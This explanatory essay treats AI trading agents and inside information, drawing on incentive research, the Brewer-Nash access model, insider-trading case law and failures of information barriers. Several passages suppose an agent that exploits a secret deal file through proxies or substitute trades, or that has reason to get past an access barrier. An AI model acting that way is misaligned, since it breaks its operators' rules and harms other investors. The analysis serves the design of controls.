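Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of use based only on a program's overall behaviour can meet all four of a set of reasonable requirements. One is that a program that uses a secret should still count as using it if the secret is replaced with a perfect predictor of it. But the predictor's effect can cancel out, leaving no trace in the program's behaviour. They therefore look for proxies in the program's internal steps, and their method works on decision trees and simple statistical models,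 where those steps are visible in the code. A language model's calculations are much harder to divide into such steps. The method also assumes that the program's owner is not trying to evade it, and people still have to judge which proxies are acceptable. For example, an agent that buys a share because of a newspaper rumour is using a proxy for the bid, but probably a legitimate one.

### When the best policy depends on the secret

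A causal influence diagram can help a designer predict, before building an agent, whether the agent would gain by using a secret. The diagram has a symbol for each variable, which may be a fact about the world, a decision by the agent, or the score the agent is trying to raise. Arrows run from causes to effects. In the bank's diagram, one chain of arrows runs from the bid to the deal file and then to the agent's order. Another runs from the bid to later share prices and then to profit, which also depends on the order.

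*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define a response incentive. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations, and it responds to a variable if changing that variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. A response incentive on a variable exists if every optimal policy responds to it. An agent that maximises profit and may trade linked shares has a response incentive on the bid, because it would earn less if it ignored the file. An agent whose only task is to track a stock market index as closely as possible may have none. It might still respond to the bid but would gain nothing by doing so.

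To check for this incentive, the designer first deletes every arrow into the decision that adds no useful information to what the agent already observes, then looks for a remaining chain of arrows from the variable to the decision. If there is one, a response incentive is possible, and whether it exists depends on the model's numerical values. If there is none, at least one optimal policy ignores the variable.

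Everitt and colleagues apply this to an imaginary university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. The best predictor's output doesn't depend on gender but does vary with race, although race is not one of its inputs. The university can remove the incentive to respond to race by withholding the name of the school from the predictor.

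This solution is an access barrier, and it leaves a different incentive in place. The university's model could still make better predictions if it found out an applicant's race. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this an observation incentive, which exists when an agent would do better by seeing a variable before deciding. If the bank withdraws the deal file, the agent cannot respond to the bid but would still profit from finding out about it, so the barrier has to withstand an agent with a reason to get past it.

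The bank also needs to distinguish responses to the bid that pass through the deal file, which it objects to, from responses to newspaper reports of the bid, which it does not. Response incentives do not make this distinction. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) leaves a version of the response incentive for separate causal paths to future work. It also warns that finding no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy.

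This analysis depends on a correct diagram. If the bank forgets that the agent can see the calendar, it will wrongly conclude that withdrawing the file removes the incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the causal relationships, and that the diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is. Their results cover a single decision by an agent that chooses optimally, whereas a trading agent makes many decisions and may make them badly.

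### Leaving one effect out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, 2022) use causal influence diagrams to change how designers score an agent in training. Their method counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen variable. In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. Their method scores each action as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing brings no benefit and the agent takes the long route.

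This could solve a related problem for the bank. An agent that drafts offer documents and also manages a portfolio containing the target's shares could profit by recommending a higher bid. If the bank didn't count the bid's effect on the portfolio in the agent's score, the agent would no longer have that incentive to recommend a higher bid.

But the method would not stop the agent from trading on the bid. If the person in the example falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. It has no incentive to cause the change, but it takes advantage of one that has already happened. An insider trader typically profits in the same way from a takeover that somebody else arranged.

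The bank could adapt the method by scoring each trade as if there had been no bid. For example, if a linked share rises by $5 and the bid caused $4 of that, the agent would receive credit for $1. If the bank made this division correctly every time, the file could not help the agent raise its score. If the bank attributed only $3 to the bid, the agent would still gain $1 a share by using the file. If the bank attributed all $5, the agent would have a reason to avoid the share whenever it knew of a bid, and that would also be a response to the secret. The bank's causal model would therefore have to be right about every asset the agent can trade. Any asset whose link to the bid it missed would be available as a substitute, as under a direct ban.

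Farquhar and colleagues list several assumptions behind their method. The designers must have the right causal graph and be able to observe the chosen variable. Experiments generally cannot measure the relevant causal effects beyond a single step, so the designers also need a simulation or further assumptions. Finally, the variable must be stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident. In a test on a simulated article recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

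### The Brewer-Nash model

In 1989, Brewer and Nash published a model of the Chinese wall that controls where information can go and does not depend on anyone's incentives. In the model, what a person or program has already read determines what it may read and write next. The database controls that Dobkin and colleagues criticised did not track what had already been read.

*Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, 2024) restates the rules precisely. The model groups files by company and companies into classes of competitors. The read rule lets an agent open a company's file if it has already read that company's files, or has read nothing about any of the company's competitors. The write rule lets an agent write to a company's file only if everything confidential it has read belongs to that company. Neither rule restricts reading sanitised data, which is public or has had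 its confidential content removed.

Suppose a firm advises two rival banks, A and B, and an oil company. Under the read rule, an agent that opens Bank A's file can no longer open Bank B's. It can still open the oil company's file, but under the write rule it then cannot write to either file it has opened. Without the write rule, the agent could copy Bank A's secrets into the oil company's file. A second agent that had read Bank B's file could then open the oil company's file and learn the secrets of both banks without breaking the read rule.

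The model's main theorem is that confidential information never leaves the files of the company it belongs to, while sanitised information can go anywhere. Another theorem implies that a firm advising five competing banks needs at least five people or agents if someone is to read each bank's files.

Capozucca and colleagues checked these results with two programs that verify mathematical proofs, and found that Brewer and Nash had not defined the flow of information or made clear whether permission to write includes permission to read. The original model also took away an agent's permission to write without saying so explicitly. After the researchers tightened the definitions, the programs confirmed all four original theorems. The programs also detected the failure in a weaker version, in which an agent keeps its permission to write after opening another company's file. The researchers did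 not try to prove the stronger property that no agent can ever receive information from two competitors, even indirectly.

The theorem covers only files inside the system, and an order to buy shares leaves the system. The bank could extend the model by treating its order system as another company's file. Once the agent had read the deal file, the write rule would stop it from placing any order, including orders for options, linked shares and index funds. This would block every substitute that requires a trade, but the agent could no longer manage the portfolio.

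### Abstention as a signal

If the agent stops trading when it opens the deal file, anyone who can see its orders will notice. A narrower rule, such as "if you know of a bid, do not trade the target's shares", has the same weakness, because following it makes the agent's behaviour depend on the secret.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 2 per cent chance that the bank is working on a bid for a certain company. The bank's agent trades that company's shares on 90 per cent of days when it knows of no bid, and never when it knows of one. After one day without a trade, the chance of a bid is

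0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 17 per cent.

After a second day without a trade the chance is 67 per cent, and after a third it is 95 per cent, provided that the agent's ordinary days without trades are independent of one another. A day without a trade is weaker evidence when the agent normally trades less often. If it normally traded the shares on 10 per cent of days, one day without a trade would raise the chance only from 2 to 2.2 per cent.

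An agent that abstains will also fail the swap test. If it bought the linked share in 41 per cent of placebo runs and never with the real file, the gap would be 41 points, almost twice the gap for the agent that exploited the file. Tschantz and colleagues' definitions cover this case because they count the absence of a message as an output. To pass, the agent would have to keep trading the target's shares exactly as it would without the information. The bank could hardly allow that where the law forbids trading while in possession of the information, whether or not the trader uses it.

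Rushby describes a weaker form of noninterference that allows information to pass through one approved channel. In one of his examples, top secret information can reach people with a lower clearance only through a trusted "downgrader". The bank could let the deal file influence trading only through the compliance department's instructions to stop. Abstaining from trading would then satisfy the definition, but it could still reveal the bid to outsiders, because the definition does not limit how much information passes through the approved channel.

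The bank could try to hide the signal by sometimes stopping the agent when there is no bid. These decoys would have to last as long as the real stops, which might mean months. If the bank instead decided by coin toss each morning whether to stop the agent for the day, ten days in a row without a trade would still raise the chance of a bid from 2 to 89 per cent. A permanent restriction, such as a ban on trading individual companies' shares, would give no signal, but it would limit the portfolio even when the bank had no deal to protect.

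## How courts and regulators separate holding information from using it

A swap test needs many runs of the same agent, some with the secret and some without it. A court can't run this test, because a defendant who traded with the secret can't make the decision again without it. American judges have disagreed since the 1990s about what the government should have to prove instead. A possession standard requires only that the defendant knowingly held material nonpublic information (MNPI) when trading, while a use standard requires that the MNPI influenced the trade.

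The Supreme Court has not settled whether a trader must use inside information to break the law, or only hold it while trading. Each federal appeals court covers its own region, called a circuit, and these courts can rule differently, so a trader who would lose in New York might win in California.

### Three traders and three appeals

Victor Teicher ran an investment firm that traded the shares of companies involved in takeovers. *Insider Trading* (Neumann, 2001) reports that a lawyer at Paul Weiss told Teicher in 1985 and 1986 about acquisitions that clients were considering. An analyst at the investment bank Drexel also gave him a confidential list of companies that the bank's clients might buy or merge with. The trial court's ruling in *United States v. Victor Teicher & Co., LP* records that he bought $710,000 of shares in Warnaco the day after Drexel added it to the list.

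The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove that Teicher traded because of the information. Teicher and a co-defendant appealed, arguing that this instruction would let a jury convict someone who had already planned a legitimate purchase and then received a tip that supported it.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the convictions in 1993. It noted that the law requires only that a deception be "in connection with" a trade, a phrase courts read loosely, that the duty to disclose material nonpublic information or abstain from trading comes from having the information, and that possession is easier to prove than use. Nelson's *Scienter Potentia Est* quotes the court's remark that "material information can not lay idle in the human brain."

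Neumann points out that the court did not need any of this to decide the case, because it held that any error in the instruction was harmless. The Second Circuit has still kept the possession standard, and Nelson cites a 2008 ruling that applied it.

*SEC v. Adler* (1998) involved a more sympathetic trader, Harvey Pegram, a founder and director of the Alabama electronics manufacturer Comptronix. On 14 September 1989, the company's board discussed the possible loss of its largest customer. Pegram sold 20,000 shares between 19 and 26 September. When Comptronix announced on 6 October that orders had fallen, its shares dropped from $3.63 to $2.63 in two days. The SEC calculated that Pegram had avoided losses of $17,625.

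In the Eleventh Circuit case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Adler* (1998), Pegram said he had been planning to sell the shares to buy an eighteen-wheel truck for his son's business. According to his evidence, the company's general counsel had approved a sale on 4 August, and his broker recalled discussing 20,000 shares with him on 1 September. An agreement with the banks that floated the company had prevented him from selling earlier. He also sold less than 3 per cent of his holding.

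The trial judge ruled for Pegram, and the SEC argued on appeal that his plan was irrelevant if he knowingly held MNPI. The appeals court chose the use standard because a possession standard would catch trades that involved no fraud, but it did not require the SEC to prove what Pegram had been thinking. Under its ruling, as Axelrod and Engelmyer explain in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, trading while holding MNPI creates a "strong inference" of use, which the defendant can rebut with evidence that the information made no difference. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court.

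The same case shows how hard such evidence can be to judge. On 15 November 1992, Comptronix's directors learned that senior managers might have falsified the accounts. At 7:53 the next morning, Pegram, who had left the company by then, made a 72-second call to one of the directors, Richard Adler. Pegram called his wife at 7:55, and at about 8:07 she told their broker to sell 50,000 shares. The couple sold 150,000 shares in all and, by the SEC's calculation, avoided losses of $2.3 million.

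However, the Pegrams' tax adviser had worked out the tax on a sale of exactly 150,000 shares that August. The Pegrams also kept about 250,000 shares, which lost some $4 million in value on the day the news came out. Both denied knowing about the fraud. After a seven-day trial, the jury could not agree on a verdict.

A trading plan made before the trader received the information records what the trader intended to do without it. This is the closest evidence a court has to a test run in which an AI agent gets a placebo file instead of the secret. However, the plan does not show that the trader would have carried it out.

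The defendant in the criminal case *United States v. Smith* (1998) was Richard Smith, a sales executive at a Californian software company. Before the company announced disappointing earnings, he sold his shares and bet that the price would fall. He told a colleague in a voicemail that he was doing this because he knew the price would drop. Another employee obtained the recording by guessing a password, and the trial judge excluded it, but the jury convicted Smith on other evidence.

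The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the conviction. It agreed that the government had to prove use. But as Axelrod and Engelmyer note, it refused to apply the inference from *Adler* in criminal cases, where the law does not allow a court to presume facts against a defendant. A jury may still infer use from the circumstances. The court gave the example of someone who has never invested before, receives MNPI, and the next day spends a large sum on options that will pay only if the price moves sharply.

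*Smith* also set a fairly low bar for use. The trial judge had told the jury that the information had to be a significant factor in the decision to sell, but did not have to be the only one. Smith could therefore have been guilty even if he would have sold some shares anyway.

### The arguments for each standard

Nelson gives the example of an employee who plans to sell her company's shares on Friday to pay the deposit on a house. Before then, she learns that a competitor is about to buy the company, but she sells as planned. Under a possession standard she is liable, although the acquisition played no part in her decision. If the announcement would have raised the share price, she is liable for a trade that her information gave her a reason to postpone.

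Supporters of the use standard say that an employee who holds inside information but sells her shares for an unrelated reason does not commit fraud. The statute behind the insider trading rules forbids people to "use or employ" a deceptive device, and the Supreme Court held in 1976, in a case about negligent auditors, that the statute requires intentional misconduct. Supporters of the possession standard reply that the employee had a duty to disclose the information or abstain from trading, and that an innocent motive does not cancel that duty. She had an unfair advantage over whoever bought her shares, whatever she planned to do with the money.

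The practical argument is stronger. Horwich, in *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid*, strongly opposes the possession standard but accepts that awareness is inherently easier to prove than use. An email or meeting minutes can show what a trader knew, but few traders write down why they traded. Even an honest trader may not know whether a secret affected the timing or size of a sale.

Supporters of the use standard answer that juries often decide questions of motive, and that timing, past habits and the choice of investment can all be evidence. But even where courts require proof of use, they infer it from possession and suspicious circumstances rather than observing it directly.

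The presumption in *Adler* is a compromise, which Nelson favours because it keeps the requirement of use without making the government's task impractical. Nelson also reports that the Seventh Circuit has taken a similar approach. The presumption puts the burden on the person who knows most about the reasons for the trade, but it also helps people who keep good records. Pegram could call on a broker, a lawyer and a tax adviser, whereas the employee in Nelson's example might have told nobody about her plan.

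### The SEC's awareness test

In August 2000 the SEC tried to end the disagreement with Rule 10b5-1, which says a trade is "on the basis of" material nonpublic information if the trader was aware of the information when making the trade. That is close to the possession standard, but the rule also has defences for some trades the information could not have caused.

One defence covers trades arranged before the trader learned the inside information. Rosenfeld sets out the conditions in *Insider Abstention and Rule 10b5-1 Plans*. The trader must have signed a binding contract, given an instruction or adopted a written plan before becoming aware of the inside information. The plan must fix the amount, price and date of the trades, contain a formula or algorithm that determines them, or give the trader no further influence over them. The trader must act in good faith and cannot deviate from the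 plan. In 2021, almost 6,000 people at about 1,700 companies reported trades under such plans.

The reference to an algorithm could cover a program that rebalances a portfolio every month by a fixed formula, if the bank wrote the formula before it learned of the bid. It would be unlikely to cover an AI agent that reads new documents and chooses its own trades, because the bank would have fixed the agent's instructions in advance, but not the trades or a formula for them.

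The other defence is for firms. A bank can know about a bid through its advisers while its traders know nothing. The rule protects the bank if the person who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the bank had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. In effect, an access barrier that worked counts as evidence that the firm did not use its information. As with Rule 14e-3, telling an informed trader not to use the information is not enough.

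Later rulings suggest that the new rule did not resolve the split between the circuits, although Neumann argued in 2001 that it had. According to Axelrod and Engelmyer, the Eighth Circuit required proof of actual use in 2008 without citing the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit did the same in 2016, relying on *Adler*.

Horwich argues that much of the rule is invalid. The statute allows the SEC to prohibit the use of deception, so in his view the SEC cannot punish someone who was merely aware of a fact. He also objects that the SEC made its own defences the only ones available. A trader like Pegram, whose genuine plan did not meet the rule's conditions, could not use it as a defence. Axelrod and Engelmyer think courts may now be more willing to reject the awareness test, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

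### Trading plans as a substitute

The defence for trading plans gave executives a possible substitute for a forbidden trade. An executive who knew undisclosed bad news could not lawfully sell shares directly, but could sign a plan for a broker to sell them the next day. The defence does not protect an executive who already has material non-public information when signing the plan, but the plan makes the sale look routine.

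Prosecutors accused Terren Peizer, the chairman of the healthcare company Ontrak, of doing this. The Justice Department's *Former CEO and Chairman of Florida-Based Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced* describes his two plans to sell shares. He adopted the first in May 2021, shortly after learning that Ontrak's largest customer had serious doubts about its contract. He adopted the second that August, about an hour after the company's negotiator told him that the customer would probably leave. Two brokers had warned him to wait before selling, but sales under each plan began the trading day after he adopted it. Six days after he adopted the August plan, Ontrak announced that it had lost the customer, and its shares fell by more than 44 per cent.

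Peizer's lawyers argued that he had disclosed the plans to Ontrak and that its compliance officer had approved them (Troutman, 2025). In June 2024 a jury convicted him of one count of securities fraud and two of insider trading. A year later the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $12.7 million.

To sentence Peizer, the judge also had to decide how much he had gained. She compared what he received for the shares with what they were worth after the news. This assumes that without the illegal trades he would have kept the shares until after the price fell. Even where a conviction depends on awareness, a court may therefore have to estimate what the trader would have done otherwise.

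The conviction no longer stands. President Trump pardoned Peizer in January 2026, and according to his lawyers at King & Spalding (2026), the judge dismissed the judgment and cancelled the forfeiture that March. Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026) reports that the SEC filed an agreement on 7 August to drop its own civil case. The dismissal is permanent, but the SEC said that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position in other cases. Peizer had appealed on the ground that the jury lacked key instructions about intent, according to the Daily Journal's *Ontrak CEO cites flawed jury instructions, seeks reversal* (2025), but the pardon seems to have ended the case before an appeals court could rule.

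The verdict still shows that prosecutors could persuade a jury to examine the motive behind a plan that appeared to follow the rules. The SEC has since made this substitute route much less useful. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and trading under it, and most other people have had to wait 30. Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, considers a repeat of Peizer's case unlikely for this reason. The waiting period works without any inquiry into motive because most such inside information becomes public or outdated before trading begins, but it would not stop an executive whose information stays secret and relevant for longer.

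### The European presumption

European law prohibits trading that uses inside information, but it presumes that someone who trades while holding such information has used it. The leading case concerned Spector Photo Group, a Belgian company that bought its own shares in 2003 to supply an employee share option scheme. Soon afterwards it published news that raised the share price, and the Belgian regulator fined it €80,000. A Belgian court asked the European Court of Justice whether the regulator had to prove that the information had caused the purchases.

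The European court ruled in 2009 that when an insider holds inside information and trades the securities it concerns, a court may presume that the insider used it, as long as the insider can rebut the presumption. The result is close to *Adler*, but the European court went further than the Ninth Circuit did in *Smith*. It accepted that fines for insider dealing might count as criminal penalties under human rights law, but held that presuming use was compatible with the presumption of innocence because defendants could challenge it.

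The European Union's market abuse regulation of 2014 kept this approach. Article 8 defines insider dealing as possessing inside information and using it to trade, and the preamble repeats the presumption. Article 9 lists situations in which possession alone does not show use. For example, a person may carry out an order that became binding before they had the information, and a bidder may use knowledge of its own bid to complete a takeover. A regulator can still find a violation if the person had an illegitimate reason for the trade.

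Article 9 also protects firms with information barriers, on stricter terms than the American rule. The firm's arrangements must effectively ensure that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone who may have influenced that person had the information. The firm must also not have encouraged or influenced the decision. If a bank's AI agent has read the deal file and sends an adviser an alert recommending the target, a regulator could argue that the bank influenced the adviser through its agent, even though the adviser knew nothing about the bid.

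### Why deciding not to trade escapes American law

The agent in the bank's takeover example could also profit by keeping shares that it had planned to sell. Rosenfeld calls this insider abstention. American law rarely penalizes it because the Supreme Court has held that violating Rule 10b-5 requires an actual trade, and because an investor who changes their mind usually leaves no record.

Some opponents of insider trading law argue against the whole prohibition because insiders can also profit by choosing when not to buy or sell. They say a ban on trades therefore cannot put insiders on an equal footing with other investors. Others could reply that abstention is a limited substitute, since only someone who already planned to trade can profit from it. For example, a person who owns no shares in a takeover target cannot gain from the bid by doing nothing.

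Trading plans solve the problem of evidence but don't remove the legal obstacle. Suppose an executive has a written plan to sell 10,000 shares, learns good news and cancels the plan. The written plan is evidence of what the executive intended to do, and companies must now disclose such cancellations every quarter. But SEC staff have said that a cancellation alone does not violate Rule 10b-5. Rosenfeld suggests that prosecutors could use other laws instead. A separate securities statute covers fraud in offers to sell as well as in sales, and the mail and wire fraud laws do not require a connection with a securities trade.

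AI agents could make it much easier to prove abstention, which is a decision not to trade because of inside information. A log might show that an agent scheduled a sale, opened the deal file and deleted the order a minute later. Without a scheduled sale, a swap test could still show that the agent sells the target's shares less often when it has the real file than when it has a substitute. Abstention is not an offence under the usual reading of Rule 10b-5, so a bank that objects to it will have to forbid it in its own rules.

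### Whose knowledge counts when an agent trades

Suppose the bank's agent reads the deal file and buys call options on the target, and its instructions do not mention options. The awareness test refers to the person who made the purchase, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Manabat found no American statute or SEC rule on insider trading that deals specifically with AI.

In July 2026, Michael and colleagues argued that regulators can ask whether the people who designed, deployed or supervised a model knew that it could use material nonpublic information in breach of a duty, or deliberately avoided finding out. Regulators would not need to decide whether the model itself knows anything. A court might then treat those employees' knowledge as the firm's. The SEC could examine who approved the agent's data sources, who set its permissions, and whether a human reviewed its output.

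On this view, the bank would be most exposed if an employee knowingly gave a trading agent access to the deal file. Insider trading would be harder to prove if the agent found the file through a fault nobody knew about, because there may be no human who had a culpable state of mind. The bank could still be liable for failing in its separate duty to maintain procedures against misuse. Michael and colleagues think this duty may pose a more direct risk to firms than a traditional insider trading charge.

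The defences for firms also pose a problem because they were written for human traders. The American rule depends on whether the "individual" who made the investment decision was aware of the information, and the European regulation refers to a "natural person". If only a bank's agent read the file and chose the trade, the bank could argue that no individual who made the decision was aware of the information. That literal reading would protect a firm for replacing an informed trader with an informed machine. A regulator would probably respond that the employee who set up the agent made the relevant decision, or that a bank with adequate policies would not have let a trading agent read the file.

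Axelrod and Engelmyer consider how a human trader might use AI to create a defence. A trader who has received a tip asks an AI system to analyse the company, gets a well-argued case for buying its shares based on public sources, and then claims to have followed that analysis. This would hardly help under a possession standard, because the trader still had the tip, but it might create reasonable doubt under a use standard. A trader could have done something similar with a search engine ten years ago, but AI produces a much more convincing case with much less effort.

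A court could test this defence by asking why the person requested an analysis of that company on that day. Someone who asked about 30 companies and bought the five best would have a much better argument than someone who asked about one company an hour after a phone call from its chief executive. The bank would need similar evidence if its agent justified a purchase with public information, because even good reasons would not show whether the agent would have looked for them without the deal file.

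The Second Circuit's remark about idle information concerned the human brain, but a bank can test an agent in ways that nobody can test a person. The results may still not answer the questions that courts ask. In the invented swap test described earlier, the deal file accounted for only about 21 of the agent's 62 purchases, or 34 per cent. In a civil case the SEC normally has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true, so these figures would not prove that the file caused any particular purchase. The "significant factor" test in *Smith* might be easier to satisfy, because the file could have strengthened the agent's reasons for a purchase it would have made anyway.

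The agent's instructions also depend on the standard. Under a possession standard, an agent that knows about the bid has to stop trading the target's shares, although stopping may reveal the bid to outsiders. Under a use standard, it could lawfully make the trades it would have made anyway, but the bank would need evidence that the file had not changed them. A bank with offices in several circuits would be wise to plan for the possession standard.

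Neither standard fully addresses substitutes. Rule 10b5-1 defines awareness in terms of information about the security traded or the company that issued it. When someone trades a linked company's shares instead, the government must show that the information was material to that company too, as it argued in *SEC v. Panuwat*. Private contracts can be much broader. Michael and colleagues warn that a confidentiality agreement may forbid a firm to use deal information to obtain any financial benefit. Such a clause is an outcome rule, so an agent could break it by buying a competitor's shares or an index fund, even if no securities law prohibited the trade.

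The law is more lenient about secrets that an agent works out from harmless facts. Under the mosaic theory, an analyst may combine public information with minor nonpublic details, as long as no single piece is both material and nonpublic. An agent that deduced a bid from satellite images and credit card data might therefore lawfully trade on its conclusion, if its data contracts allowed it. But the theory has a poor record as a defense for people who also had inside tips. Axelrod and Engelmyer list several prominent defendants who tried it and failed, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam.

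### A use rule written for an algorithm

In November 2025 the US government and the software company RealPage proposed a settlement with detailed limits on how an algorithm may use confidential information. RealPage recommends apartment rents to landlords, and the government had accused it of basing those recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement, whose terms RealPage agreed to follow while the court considered them. According to Newsday, RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing.

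The settlement starts from the principle that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' confidential data. It applies this rule on use largely by limiting what data the software receives for each calculation. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only public data and the property owner's own confidential data. The limit also excludes rivals' nonpublic figures that a landlord has obtained elsewhere and entered by hand. Because those figures should never reach the calculation, nobody has to work out whether they influenced a particular recommendation.

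Training is harder because a model keeps what it learned even after its developers remove the data. The settlement allows RealPage to train models on confidential data from many landlords only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Only about 7 per cent of leases last longer than 12 months, so the parties agreed to treat lease data as inactive after 16 months. The terms also limit how local a model's predictions can be. Existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on confidential data may not distinguish between areas smaller than the country.

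These limits make the retained information less useful without requiring RealPage to prove that the models have forgotten it. They suit rent data because rents change gradually and the data loses much of its commercial value within a year or so. They would suit takeovers less well, because information about a bid keeps its full value until the bid becomes public. A bank could not make a live deal file safe for its agent by waiting a fixed number of months.

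The settlement contains exceptions. If a new building lacks the two years of records that the software needs, and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use confidential data from another owner's property, but only from a different metropolitan area. It may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that period by up to 18 months.

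Some terms of the RealPage settlement restrict ways the software could raise rents without using confidential information. RealPage can estimate demand with "synthetic curves", which it constructs without any transaction records or nonpublic data. Rents could still move together if competing landlords all used the same curve, so the settlement forbids RealPage to use one curve for competing properties with different owners. It also requires any limits on price changes to apply equally to increases and decreases, because the government had accused RealPage of designing features that held rents up.

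## How information barriers have failed in financial firms

American information barriers grew out of a leak at the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch. In 1966 Merrill was arranging a bond sale for Douglas Aircraft when it learned that Douglas's profits would be much lower than expected. Merrill's underwriters, the staff who organise such sales, told its sales department, which told several large investors. Those investors sold Douglas shares before the news became public. When Merrill settled with the SEC in 1968, its penalties included a 21-day suspension of the New York office that dealt with those investors. Merrill also promised procedures to keep its underwriters' confidential information from the rest of the firm, and other firms adopted similar rules.

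Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a 1988 statute, made such procedures compulsory for brokers. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act places the same duty on firms that manage other people's money. A firm can break either law without making an improper trade, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) stressed to clients after the SEC's case against the trading firm Virtu.

### A password that everyone knew

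Virtu Americas executes orders for large institutions and also trades shares for its own profit. The traders working for Virtu's own profit should not have been able to see the customers' orders. A trader who knows that a pension fund has been buying a company's shares all day can guess that it will buy more tomorrow, and can buy some first.

The SEC's *Virtu Financial Inc. and Virtu Americas LLC* (2023) summarises the agency's complaint of 12 September 2023. The complaint alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the firm could open a database of completed customer orders using either of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff widely shared. The database showed who each customer was and what they had traded. The SEC also accused Virtu of misleading customers, including by telling some that only employees who needed this information could see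 it.

Virtu Americas agreed to a final judgment without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court entered it on 2 December 2025, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). The judgment required the firm to pay $2.5 million and obey section 15(g) in future. The SEC dropped all its other claims, including fraud claims that had survived a motion to dismiss, according to the National Law Review. No court decided whether the barrier was as weak as the SEC said.

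An open database would expose an AI agent to restricted information in the same way, and probably sooner. A trader has to decide to look, whereas an agent that has to find everything relevant to a share may search the database routinely.

### Staff who work on both sides

Some leaks come from people who need the information to do their jobs. In January 2024 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million to settle with the SEC and federal prosecutors over block trades, which are private sales of very large numbers of shares. News of a block trade usually pushes the share price down, so sellers had asked the bank to keep their plans confidential. The SEC found that Pawan Passi, who ran the desk handling these trades, and a colleague had told favoured investors about some sales in advance. The investors bet that the shares would fall and later bought shares from the bank to close their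 bets. Having these buyers ready reduced the bank's own risk of being left with stock it struggled to sell.

The SEC also found that the bank had not prevented Passi's desk, which was on the "private" side of the information barrier, from discussing some block trades with a trading division on the "public" side. Better passwords would not have prevented this, because Passi's desk had to know about the sale to sell the shares.

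Many brokers manage contacts like these through a control room, a compliance unit that learns of each deal, keeps the watch and restricted lists, and decides who may cross the wall. Some senior executives, lawyers and risk managers sit "above the wall" because they oversee departments on both sides of it. Proskauer's *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* reports that SEC examiners who reviewed these arrangements in 2012 were concerned about how much contact groups holding MNPI had with other groups inside and outside the firm.

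### Decisions that nobody wrote down

The examiners also objected to a lack of documentation, according to Mondaq's *Preventing Misuse of Material Information by BDs*. If a banker phones the control room to clear a conversation with a trader and nobody makes a note, a reviewer can't later check what the trader heard or when. According to JD Supra, some more careful firms tracked which employees had opened electronic sources of confidential information, and monitored key cards and network permissions to confirm that only authorised staff could reach sensitive areas. Others tailored reports of unusual trades to the kind of information they were protecting.

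A firm can also leave a substitute route open by having no policy that covers it. Sound Point, an investment adviser, managed collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), funds that hold many companies' loans and sell slices of the combined income to investors. It had joined a group of lenders to one troubled company and received confidential information about that company. In July 2019, Sound Point sold slices of CLOs that held the company's loans. Bad news about the company then became public, and the loans lost more than half their value.

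In August 2024, the SEC charged Sound Point with failing to keep adequate written policies on trading collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) while holding material nonpublic information about the loans inside them. Sound Point paid $1.8 million. The SEC did not accuse it of insider trading. Investors in a CLO bear part of the loss on a bad loan, just as investors in an index fund receive part of the gain from a takeover. A compliance officer who checked only for trades in the borrower's loans would therefore have missed the CLO sale.

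### Analysts who helped the bankers

In the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, investment banks had barriers between their research analysts and their bankers, but both sides gained from ignoring them. Companies were more likely to hire a bank whose analysts praised their shares. Twelve banks eventually agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over analysts who had published favourable research to help win this business (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*). The barriers had to block influence as well as information, because analysts could tell what the bankers wanted them to write without learning anything confidential.

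The settlement, which courts approved in 2003 and 2004, imposed special rules on the twelve banks. One required a chaperone for every communication between research and investment banking, whatever its form or content. A court relaxed some of the rules in 2010. In 2015 FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, introduced Rule 2241, which covers the same conflicts at all firms. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that the banks asked in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms, and that the agency consented on 5 December. The court later approved the change.

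Rule 2241 gives firms more discretion than the settlement did. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), the banks argued that the rule allowed harmless contacts that the settlement had often required legal or compliance staff to supervise. Firms must still have barriers that insulate analysts from bankers, but they can decide when chaperones are appropriate. Bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and firms may not pay analysts for contributions to investment banking.

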